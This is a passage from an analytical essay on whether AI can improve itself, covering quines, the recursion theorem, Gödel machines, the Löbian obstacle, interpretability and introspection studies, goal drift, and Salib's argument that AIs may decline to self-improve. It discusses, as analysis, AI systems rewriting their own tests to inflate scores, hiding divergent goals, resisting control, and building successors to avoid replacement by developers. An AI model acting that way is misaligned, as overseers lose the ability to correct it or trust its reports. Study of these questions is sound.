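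It is also uncertain whether culture caused the human leap. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, warns against assuming that a trait that distinguishes modern humans must have started the change. Chihuahuas now differ greatly from wolves in temperament, but nobody explains this by saying that their ancestors were unusually loyal. Without knowing how much of the leap came from culture, neither side can say how much of it AI could repeat through better algorithms.

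### Who has to prove what

Nobody can describe a change that would put AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, or prove that none exists. Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on those who deny that one exists. He accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that all the large ones are behind us. Humans are a young species, and they can't rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware. rwallace protested in 2010 that no one can formally prove a negative outside mathematics. A reader replied that telling people they no longer need to worry about something also takes unusually strong evidence.

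The burden of proof should depend on the claim. The human case and the abilities that machines could have and people don't are enough to show that another leap is possible. Anyone who claims that another leap is likely, or that self-modification will cause it, has to name the change and show that changes of that kind produce large gains, which Yudkowsky's argument from evolution doesn't do. Anyone who claims that another leap is impossible has to show that there is a limit close to the human level, and neither rwallace nor Christiano did.

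Governments can reasonably prepare for AI to make such a leap, since no one has ruled it out, but one disputed example from biology isn't enough to forecast that it will. Alexander came to a similar view after Christiano convinced him not to give the chimpanzee comparison too much weight.

### The threefold test

The argument fails if it assumes that humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees only because human brains are about three times as large. If the computing power that developers use to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year, it triples roughly every eight months. If any tripling were enough to cause a leap like ours, AI would have made almost nine such leaps in six years, and it has made none.

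The number of weights in a model is a closer counterpart to brain size than training compute is. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so tripling both would take nine times the compute, or about sixteen months of growth at the same rate. The comparison would still predict far more leaps than have occurred. Alexander notes that GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, which is more than six doublings. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that many abilities seemed to appear together in GPT-3, but the change was far smaller than the one from ape to human.

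The same pattern appears in biology. By Alexander's rough figures, the number of neurons about quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The earlier increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but mathematics and spaceships came only after the later one.

A tripling might still matter a great deal if it carried a system past a threshold, and the test can't rule that out. But then the threshold would explain the leap, and we can't tell from the sizes of ape and human brains where the next one lies, if there is one. If larger versions of existing designs can reach it, AI could cross it within months.

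## What does complete self-knowledge cost a program?

XiXiDu claimed that self-modification takes more self-knowledge than a system has the resources to get. Whether that is right depends on the kind of self-knowledge needed. A program might have a copy of its own code, be able to predict what it will do, or be able to tell whether a change to its code would be an improvement. Keeping a copy takes very few resources. Predicting what the program will do usually takes more than running it, and no program can judge every possible change correctly.

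### A copy of its own code

At first sight, a program can't contain a full description of itself. The description would have to include the description, which would have to include another, and so on without end. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file, avoids this problem. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
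```

The first half of the line stores a text template for the whole line under the name c. The template has a gap, marked %r, where its own text belongs. The second half fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the original line character for character. (Python turns the double percent sign into a single one.) The program avoids an infinite regress by using the template twice, once as the pattern and once as the text to insert, so the template never has to contain a copy of itself.

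John von Neumann used the same trick in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how the machine works. One part builds whatever a tape describes, and another copies the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs both and attaches the copied tape to the new machine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem. For any program p that takes two inputs, the first of which is the code of some program, there is a program p* such that p*(d) = p(p*, d) for every input d. This means p* does what p would do if it were given the code of p*. A programmer can therefore write any program as though it had access to its own code. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), the theorem holds in any programming language that meets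 a few basic conditions, and its uses include programs that recognise their own code.

Complete self-knowledge takes little extra storage. A program that carries its own description is roughly twice as long, since it holds both the description and the working code. An AI on an ordinary computer doesn't need a built-in description if it has permission to read its own files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If self-knowledge means having access to a complete description of oneself, XiXiDu's claim is false.

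A program can have its own code without knowing what that code will do. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the recursion theorem to show that a system capable of running any program can hold a complete theory of itself, but warns against confusing determinism with predictability.

### Predicting what it will do

A program could try to predict its own behaviour by simulating itself. When XiXiDu asked in 2010 whether an intelligence could do that, a commenter called Perplexed replied that it could, though only at reduced speed and perhaps with extra memory.

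A simulated program runs more slowly because the simulator has to look up each instruction, work out what it does and update its record of the simulated machine, which takes several instructions of its own. If it takes ten, simulating one second of the program takes ten seconds. If the program starts simulating itself as soon as it runs, so does the simulated copy. After 1,000 seconds, the first copy has got through 100 seconds, the copy inside it 10, and the next one 1. The nesting isn't a problem in itself, but every copy lags behind the original. A program that simulates itself step by step on its own computer therefore can't compute what it will do before it does it, though a faster computer could.

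Predicting what a program will do sometimes takes less computation than running it. If part of a program adds up the numbers from one to a million, a formula gives the answer without a million additions. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that a self-improving AI may have no such shortcuts, so that it "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." This is probably true of some of an AI's computations, but nobody has shown that it is true of everything that would be useful for an AI to predict about itself.

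Memory is another limit. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so a record that can describe any of them also needs 2ⁿ possible values, which takes up the whole memory. Three bits, for example, have eight states, but storing any three-bit state together with one yes-or-no answer would take sixteen. Yampolskiy concludes that a system needs all of its memory to model itself and has none left for the result. He argues that adding memory doesn't help because the new memory becomes part of the system and also has to be modelled.

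The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to a complete record of the system's present state, for any state it could be in. Code often takes up a small part of memory, and in practice the contents of memory are usually repetitive enough to compress. A computer can also pause and save a snapshot to a disk. The snapshot leaves out the disk's new contents, but it is a complete record of the computer just before the save, and a program can analyze it for as long as necessary.

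A program also has difficulty reading values that change while it reads them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the example of the instruction pointer, the number that identifies a computer's next instruction. It changes many times while the program is reading it. The program can sometimes deduce the pointer's value at a given moment by analysing its own code, but Schmidhuber accepts that other values may be impossible to deduce.

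More time and memory would ease all these problems, but they can't remove the limit shown by a diagonal argument. Suppose someone claims to have a method that always correctly predicts from any program's code whether the program will choose left or right. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the prediction is "left", the program goes right, so the method is wrong about this program. The same argument applies to any other method. Likewise, no program can always correctly announce its own choice in advance if it responds to the announcement by doing the opposite.

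A program that does what it announces avoids this problem. It can work out what to do, announce it and then do it, although it has in effect already chosen by the time it makes the announcement. An AI trying to improve itself has little reason to act against its own predictions, so the diagonal argument still allows useful predictions even though it rules out a perfect general predictor.

### Judging a change

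A self-improving system also needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, a task known as the halting problem. One program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could determine whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been unable to do since 1742.

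Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Performing better than the current version is one such behaviour.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects them. Ideally the gate would always reach a verdict, never accept a change that isn't an improvement and never reject one that is. No gate can do all three. The proof constructs a new version of the AI that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Even a gate that decides partly at random and is allowed up to a one-in-three chance of error is impossible. Hiding the gate's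 code makes the version that defeats it harder to find, but that version still exists. Moser and colleagues say that the mathematics is classical and that their contribution is applying it to self-improvement.

These are worst cases, and a time limit is enough to avoid them. Suppose the gate runs each new version for a fixed number of steps and scores only what it does in that time. Running the gate takes longer than the limit, so the troublesome version can't compute the gate's verdict before its time is up, and it scores nothing. If there are also only finitely many proposals, the gate can test them all and find one that improves the timed score, if any does.

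But the timed score may not measure what people care about. Moser and colleagues construct an example, illustrated here with ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to five and the gate has correctly accepted every update, but the program can solve only half the tasks it once could. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

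A system can also check a proof somebody else supplies. In 2010, XiXiDu wondered whether something like the halting problem would prevent an AI from verifying its successor. Perplexed replied that the halting problem concerns arbitrary programs, including ones so badly written that nobody can say what they do. A designer usually has reasons for expecting a program to work and can turn those reasons into a proof. Checking that proof is "an almost trivial task", because a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule.

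XiXiDu took this to mean that checking the code itself was trivial, but Perplexed clarified that the hard part is finding the proof. Another commenter, a doctoral student in program verification, said that every problem in the field was, in general, as hard as the halting problem. Researchers made progress by considering only programs that people would actually write, though nobody had defined that class precisely. XiXiDu also asked who would check the checker, and was told that tools such as Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, keep the part people have to trust small enough to inspect.

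### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an AI that changes itself only when it has a proof. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, the resources that computing uses, and a utility function, which is a formula for the machine's expected rewards over its remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber notes that the axioms can include the machine's own code without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print itself.

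The machine searches for a rewrite of its code together with a proof that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, each such rewrite is the best available relative to the utility function and the original way of searching. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better has to take all those later possibilities into account.

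The difficulty is the time needed to search for proofs. Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With ten options for each line, there are a hundred possible proofs of two lines and 10⁵⁰ of fifty lines. Schmidhuber's method instead tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each program w a share of the time equal to its probability P(w), which shrinks as the program gets longer. If w needs f steps to produce the proof, the whole search needs at most about f/P(w) steps.

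The factor 1/P(w) stays the same as the problems get harder, so in theory the search has the best possible order of growth, but the factor can be enormous. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search could take about 10²³ steps, which is more than 3,000 years on a computer that performs a trillion steps a second. A Gödel machine may rewrite its search to run faster, but it first has to find a proof with the slow version.

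Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the search twice as fast, which is almost certainly worth the short time the change takes. But the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove, however large. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs lets through no bad changes but misses infinitely many good ones. One reason is that the old program might run for ever on a problem that the new one solves. Watching the old program can't confirm that it will never finish, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this in every case where it is true.

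Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine. Several later systems use the name, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they rely on tests and statistics instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor

An AI faces a further difficulty with proofs when it wants to hand over to a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. Suppose the successor will take any action it can prove safe. Before building it, the first AI wants to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the first AI is trying to prove that its own reasoning is reliable.

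Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what a program can prove about its own reliability. If a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", the system can already prove the statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer." A system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could prove every statement, including that zero equals one, and would be useless.

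An AI that builds a successor can approve the successor's future actions only where it could have proved them safe itself, which removes much of the point of building a better reasoner. It can fully trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor would then need an even weaker one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this problem, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle, for a chain of agents that each have to prove that building the next one serves a goal. The obstacle also applies to self-modification: according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine that considers rewriting its code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound.

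Two papers propose ways around this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless chain can justify the next, and no agent's deductive strength falls below a fixed level. It also suggests letting the successor think but not act, or forbidding the machine to rewrite certain parts of itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead uses a logic in which agents don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem no longer follows.

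Another way is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoning that gives estimates and revises them when new arguments appear, and finds that Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. People do something similar when they rely on a colleague who is better at mathematics because of the colleague's good record, without proof that the colleague is always right. The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that an AI's goals will survive many rewrites, but an AI willing to act on good evidence can still improve itself.

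### Can a system outgrow its own understanding?

Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could produce something more complex than themselves, as living things have done. He thought that machines below a critical size can only build simpler ones, but that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". His self-copying machine shows how this could work. If someone adds a new part to the machine and to the description on its tape, all its descendants inherit the part. Random errors in the part's description occasionally make the part better, and the descendants inherit that improvement too.

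Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely or said how large the critical size was. Bacteria are presumably above it, since they reproduce and evolve. The threshold therefore counters the objection that a machine can never build anything more complex than itself, but it isn't evidence that AI faces a barrier near the human level.

Yampolskiy raises the opposite worry, that a system could start out understanding itself completely and lose that ability as it improves. As a system becomes more complex, he says, it "may take exponentially more intelligence to understand itself". He compares this to a squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand a squirrel's brain. He calls the problem the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

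He suggests this without measurements or proof. How likely it is depends on how the system is built. If every part affects every other, a system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of interacting parts, and one with 1,000 has almost half a million. If the parts are mostly separate, as in well-organised software, an engineer can improve one without understanding the rest, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts. The squirrel example also exaggerates the problem, because squirrels can't write down what they learn or divide the work among thousands of colleagues.

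Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the original program could already solve it, since the rewrite was part of the solution, and this contradicts the assumption. But the argument works only if "can solve" includes whatever the program could solve after improving itself. By that definition, a child who could later learn calculus can already do it. The argument shows that self-modification can't take a closed program beyond what it could in principle compute, but an AI that solves in a day what used to take it a thousand years has still improved a great deal.

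Yampolskiy reports a more precise limit from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Mahoney considered a program that outputs an improved version of itself, which outputs a further improved version, and so on. He measured each version by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and showed that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because "start with the first program and repeat the process n times" fully describes the nth version, and only the number n in that description gets longer. After a million generations, writing down n takes 20 bits.

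Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge. That is true if knowledge means information that nobody could have computed from the starting program, but the system could still gain a lot of ability. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a complete table of best moves has hardly any more algorithmic complexity than the rules. Yet anyone who had the table would be unbeatable. The bound also assumes that the system gets no outside information, whereas a real AI can run experiments and read new data.

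Yampolskiy himself plays down some of the formal limits in a later paper, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He writes that a machine can be superintelligent without solving the problems that no program can solve, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

### A theorem about introspection

Zhang and colleagues have tried to turn von Neumann's threshold into a condition for recursive self-improvement. Their theorem concerns programs that can make any change to any part of their own code and can still do so afterwards. It assumes self-containment, which means that nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code, and directedness, which means that the program itself computes each change from its current code and its inputs. These assumptions allow rewards from outside but exclude random damage and edits by an engineer. Any finite program that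 meets these conditions must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading and expanding that description.

If a program can make any change to its own code, it can make the change that alters nothing, which requires it to output its entire code. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, and by assumption the program can't get the copy from outside. So it has to store a description of its code and rebuild the code from that, much as a quine does.

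This kind of self-knowledge requires little of a program. Zhang and colleagues go further and conjecture that lasting self-improvement without human help requires introspection, meaning that a system can simulate and evaluate its own operation. The architecture they define includes a self-simulator, but the proof that the architecture is necessary establishes the need for only the description and the mechanism for expanding it.

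The theorem also does not show that a system with the required structure will get better. A companion theorem states that such a program can reach any possible code by repeatedly changing itself. But the proof relies on an evaluator that accepts everything and a procedure that runs through all possible texts in order, so the program would reach useless code as surely as brilliant code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results neither guarantee better performance nor establish that current language models have this structure.

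The assumption of self-containment also excludes the easiest case, in which the operating system lets an AI open the files that hold its code and weights. The theorem doesn't apply to such an AI, which needs no internal description of itself. Zhang and colleagues consider it dependent on external scaffolding and therefore not fully autonomous. That may matter for a definition of autonomy, but the only outside help here is a command to read a file.

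## How much self-knowledge does self-improvement need?

Evolution improved our ancestors' brains without understanding them, but only through an enormous number of failures. An AI that doesn't understand itself would also need some other way to find good changes, and some ways take far more resources than others.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an AI could master any ability without outside help if it had informative feedback that matches what people want, broad enough experience, and enough computing resources. Schaul doesn't require the AI to understand its own workings. The position paper deliberately ignores near-term feasibility, so it doesn't show that anyone can meet these conditions.

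### Routes that need little understanding

Trial and selection is the method of self-improvement that requires the least self-knowledge. A program makes random changes to copies of itself, tests the copies and keeps the best. It has to know how to make variants that still run, but not why one variant beats another. If one random change in a thousand helps and each test costs $10, an improvement costs about $10,000 on average. If the program understood itself well enough for one proposed change in twenty to help, the average cost would fall to $200.

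The tests have to be good enough to distinguish real gains from luck. Suppose a program solves 50% of its tasks, and its test should catch four out of five real gains and pass only one in twenty useless changes. The program has to try about 300 tasks with each version to detect a rise to 60%, and about 31,000 to detect a rise to 51%. Some useless changes will still pass, so the program has to test the changes that pass again on new tasks. A system that improves in many tiny steps could use most of its resources on testing.

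Editing one part takes more knowledge, but only of that part. A programmer replacing a search routine has to know what the routine receives and what it must return. They measure the new routine's speed and accuracy, then check that the whole program still works. This takes little work in well-organised software, but the gain is limited. If the routine takes 20% of the running time, making it twice as fast saves 10% of the total, and no improvement to it can save more than 20%.

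*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that the part of a system that makes a change has to stay fixed while it does so. This restricts the order of changes more than what the system can eventually change, since a program can use its old editor to write a new one and then switch. Perrier is more concerned about a system that can also rewrite the tests it uses to judge changes. Such a system could raise its score by making the tests easier. Perrier notes that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agent code and tests the results, keep their benchmarks fixed.

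Agent code is the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It is convenient to modify because it is far smaller than the model and people wrote it to be readable. A model can rewrite it with the same skills it uses on any other program, which requires no knowledge of what the model's own weights do. Most of the work is running the new agent on enough test tasks, and the model needs no training. But because the model stays the same, any gains have to come from using its existing abilities better.

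An AI can also improve the methods or data used for training. To do this, it needs to know how learning systems behave in general, much as a human researcher does. It compares small trial models before training a large one. But a hundred trials that each use 1% of the computing power of the full training run together use as much as the full run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

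Schaul describes how a mathematical system could produce its own training material by writing proofs. An automatic checker marks them, and the correct ones earn a reward that improves the system. Nobody needs to know which weights store the mathematics. The method depends on a reliable checker, which most subjects lack. Without one, training on a model's own output can be harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe the danger of "model collapse", in which successive models learn from earlier models' output and lose the variety of the original data.

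Training a successor from scratch requires a design, data, computers and working training code, but it doesn't require understanding what the finished weights will mean. Human developers already build models this way without being able to interpret their weights. The drawback is that it takes a full training run, and the successor must then be tested on everything it is supposed to do, because findings about the old model's weights may not apply to the new ones.

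These routes can all contribute to recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes that people disagree about how strong the feedback from better models to further improvements must be to count as recursive self-improvement. However strong the feedback is, an AI could take part while knowing no more about its own weights than its human developers do.

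### Editing the weights

XiXiDu's premise is much stronger for an AI that tries to redesign its own neural network the way a programmer redesigns software. Training sets billions of weights by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce errors, and it leaves no labels or comments explaining what each weight contributes.

Networks also represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. It can represent the first by the activity (1, 0), the second by (−0.5, 0.87) and the third by (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then has the same value for the second and third concepts, so nobody can tell them apart from that neuron alone. A large model does something similar with thousands of neurons in each layer, and a change meant for one concept can disturb many others.

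Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. In 2024 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 such networks for Google's Gemma 2 models. The work took about 15% of the computing power used to train the nine-billion-weight version. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of recorded activity, over a million times the size of that version's weights.

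XiXiDu was therefore right that studying a system can take far more storage than the system itself. But Google could afford the storage, and the study took much less computation than training the model. The larger difficulty is that the result was a list of concepts, and an engineer redesigning a network also has to know how the concepts interact.

Progress on that problem has been slower. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that understanding the results took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. AI could do some of that work, but a person would still need a way to check its explanations.

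But an AI can change weights without understanding them. The usual training method calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. This takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. Zhang and colleagues also describe GENOME, which applies evolutionary operations to small add-on sets of weights. An AI that can start such a process can modify itself without reading its own network. It needs to understand the network much better only to make a large, deliberate redesign and know the effects in advance.

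*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that AIs may one day understand their own weights, or work out how to build a more comprehensible AI. Building a more comprehensible AI would avoid the need to read the old weights, but nobody has yet shown that such a design can match the abilities of the largest neural networks.

### Asking the model

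A model's description of how it works can be wrong, which makes self-knowledge much harder to get. In the 2025 Anthropic study, for example, when Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human texts.

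Later that year Lindsey tested whether Claude models could ever detect their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a word, then added it to the network during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked it to say whether it noticed one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. In 100 runs with no injection, it never claimed to notice one.

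In the successful cases, Claude reported an injection before it had named the injected word, so it couldn't have guessed from its own use of the word that something had happened. But injected patterns are artificial, so detecting one doesn't show that a model can observe its normal thinking. Claude also missed most of the injections, with a success rate of 20% even under the best conditions.

Models may have useful information about some of their habits without special access to how they process language. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose risky options, using data that never described this as a preference. Afterwards, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. But when Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, each model's answers predicted its own internal probabilities no better than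 another model with nearly the same knowledge would be expected to.

In their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues call models' present ability "quasi-introspection". They find no evidence that models have complete access to their own workings, and suggest that the networks' structure may be partly responsible. One reason is that a model produces each word in a single forward pass with a limited number of steps, which leaves little room to simulate its own network.

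Even a perfect report that the network was thinking about bread wouldn't show which weights to change to make it better at chemistry. Outside feedback is more useful for that. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that revised their reasoning without such feedback often made it worse. Some models also failed to correct a mistake even after being shown where it was. Self-reports could still suggest changes worth testing, but today they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

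### Is the new system better, and does it have the same goals?

Every route to self-improvement requires testing, and the effort depends on how long each task takes as well as on the number of tasks. If a successor is supposed to manage a month-long project, testing it could take a month unless it works faster than people or the tester can find a shorter task that predicts the result. Testing for rare failures also takes many trials. A system has to complete about 3,000 trials without failing before a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand.

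XiXiDu's question about proving an improved version safe also matters to an AI that has a goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) summarises an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that a rational agent should never turn itself into one with different goals. The new agent would probably do less for the old goals, however capable it was.

Goals are harder to test than abilities because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it couldn't use. It had apparently learned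 to value keys at least as much as chests, and no test with a shortage of keys could have revealed that.

To find such a mistake, a tester has to think of a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. This is difficult when the new system is more capable than the tester and will face situations that nobody has seen. Tests can lower the risk, but a finite number of them can't guarantee how the system will act in every future case.

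Small risks also accumulate. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and the risks are independent, the chance that the original goals survive 100 generations is about 37%. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* finds, in a mathematical model, that if an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, the ability to modify itself can make its misalignment grow exponentially. Other defects, such as an inaccurate picture of the world, did not compound this way in the model.

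A developer could require each AI to help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that making this work over many generations would presumably be even harder than steering one system. The requirement would also preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones. *SAHOO* (2026) less ambitiously monitors several signs of drift during self-improvement and penalises changes that break set constraints. This can catch the kinds of drift it measures, but those measurements may not capture the goals people care about.

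### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib, a law professor, argues that AI self-improvement is less likely than people think because goals are hard to preserve. People worry that an AI more capable than they are might have different goals and take resources or resist control. An AI that could build a more capable AI would have the same reason to worry. Salib says this worry can be read as a metaphor, since the argument depends only on how a goal-seeking system would act.

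Reusing the first AI's reward to train its successor wouldn't solve the problem. In Salib's example, designers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. To avoid this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goal among billions of weights, which it can't yet do.

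Salib thinks that even exact copies of an AI, which have the same weights, can have conflicting goals. If an AI's goal is for itself to bend as much metal as possible, each copy's goal is to bend the metal itself, so the copies would compete for metal. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere.

Whether an AI stops therefore depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and giving an improved system the right goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. The AI would then understand the danger by the time it could improve itself, and would wait until it could control the improved system's goals. He predicts that AI capabilities will plateau at roughly the human level, at least if AIs get to decide. If the ability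 to control goals came first, an AI would have no reason to wait.

The economist Joshua Gans had made a related argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He assumes that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, so an AI that builds a specialist in gaining power risks losing control to it. Salib considers the assumption too strong and tries to reach a similar conclusion without it.

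One reply is that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. An AI could buy faster computers, add a calculator, or run temporary copies of itself for an hour and delete them. Salib accepts that hardware is relatively safe, but he thinks new chips would take time and attract human attention. He also thinks a large increase in speed might itself change an AI's priorities. He may be right about very large increases. But even on his argument, an AI would have little reason to refuse a better file-search tool, and many modest improvements could add up.

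An AI might also accept the danger because staying the same is dangerous too. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is. If it builds a successor, the successor has a 50% chance of sharing that goal and, if it does, an 80% chance of achieving it. Building the successor raises the overall chance to 40%, so it is the better bet. An AI that expects a rival to take over, or its developers to replace it, could reasonably make this choice. Salib's conclusion holds only if the expected loss from a change of goals exceeds the expected gain from greater ability.

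Even if 99 out of 100 AIs decline to build a successor, the remaining one still can. Salib anticipates this and argues, from work in game theory, that AIs could cooperate to prevent a race more easily than people can. But the cautious AIs would have to identify and restrain the careless one, perhaps across rival companies whose owners want the race to continue.

People's choices are the most serious difficulty for Salib's prediction. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that AI systems already help to develop their successors. They do so because developers assign them the work, and a model that handles training code as an ordinary programming task may have no long-term goal to protect. Human developers have also continued to improve AI after many of them publicly acknowledged the danger, which Salib attributes to competition. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, AIs that can improve themselves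 can be expected to do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib gives good reasons to doubt that this is automatic, but a motive for caution wouldn't make AIs technically unable to improve themselves.

XiXiDu's claim that self-modification is infeasible holds only for an AI that, before making a large change to its own network, requires either an understanding of the change or proof that its goals will persist. Nobody can currently provide either for a large neural network. An AI that accepts test results in place of understanding can improve itself with the knowledge an ordinary engineer has, though testing will take more resources as the gains get smaller and the tasks get longer. Relying on tests also makes it more likely that the improved system will have goals that neither its predecessor nor its developers intended.

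## Does each generation of AI take a doubling of resources?

XiXiDu's remaining claim is that the next step will take a doubling of resources. It rests on rwallace's rule that each doubling brings about the same increase in capability. Anyone checking that rule must first decide what "the same" means and which resources have to double.

### Two readings of the rule

Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale, and doubling its resources raises the score to 110. Later doublings might each add another 10 points or another 10%.

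| Doublings | Resources | Score if each doubling adds 10 points | Score if each doubling adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 4 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 32 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 300 | 673 |

The scores differ by only one point after two doublings, which few real tests could detect, but after twenty doublings one score is more than twice the other. We therefore can't tell from a short record of progress which reading is right.

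The fixed-points rule gives a straight line on a semi-log graph, where every doubling of resources takes up the same width and the vertical axis has an ordinary scale. The percentage rule gives a straight line on a log-log graph, where every doubling of the score also takes up the same height. The formula for the percentage rule is capability = a × Rᵏ, where R is resources, a is the starting level and k is the slope of the line.

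rwallace, who meant the percentage rule, gave chip design as the clearest example, with a doubling of output for each doubling of input. That means k = 1, so twice the resources give twice the capability and returns don't diminish at all. In the table k is about 0.14, and doubling the score takes roughly 150 times the resources. The same rule covers both cases, so it says very little until someone measures k.

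### Chess and a logarithmic scale

Researchers have since measured how playing strength relates to computing power in chess, one of rwallace's first examples. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. This is about 73 points per doubling in chess and 74 in Go.

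These figures seem to strongly support the fixed-points reading. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess to illustrate sharply diminishing returns to computing power, and calls Elo "the natural measure of chess-playing skill."

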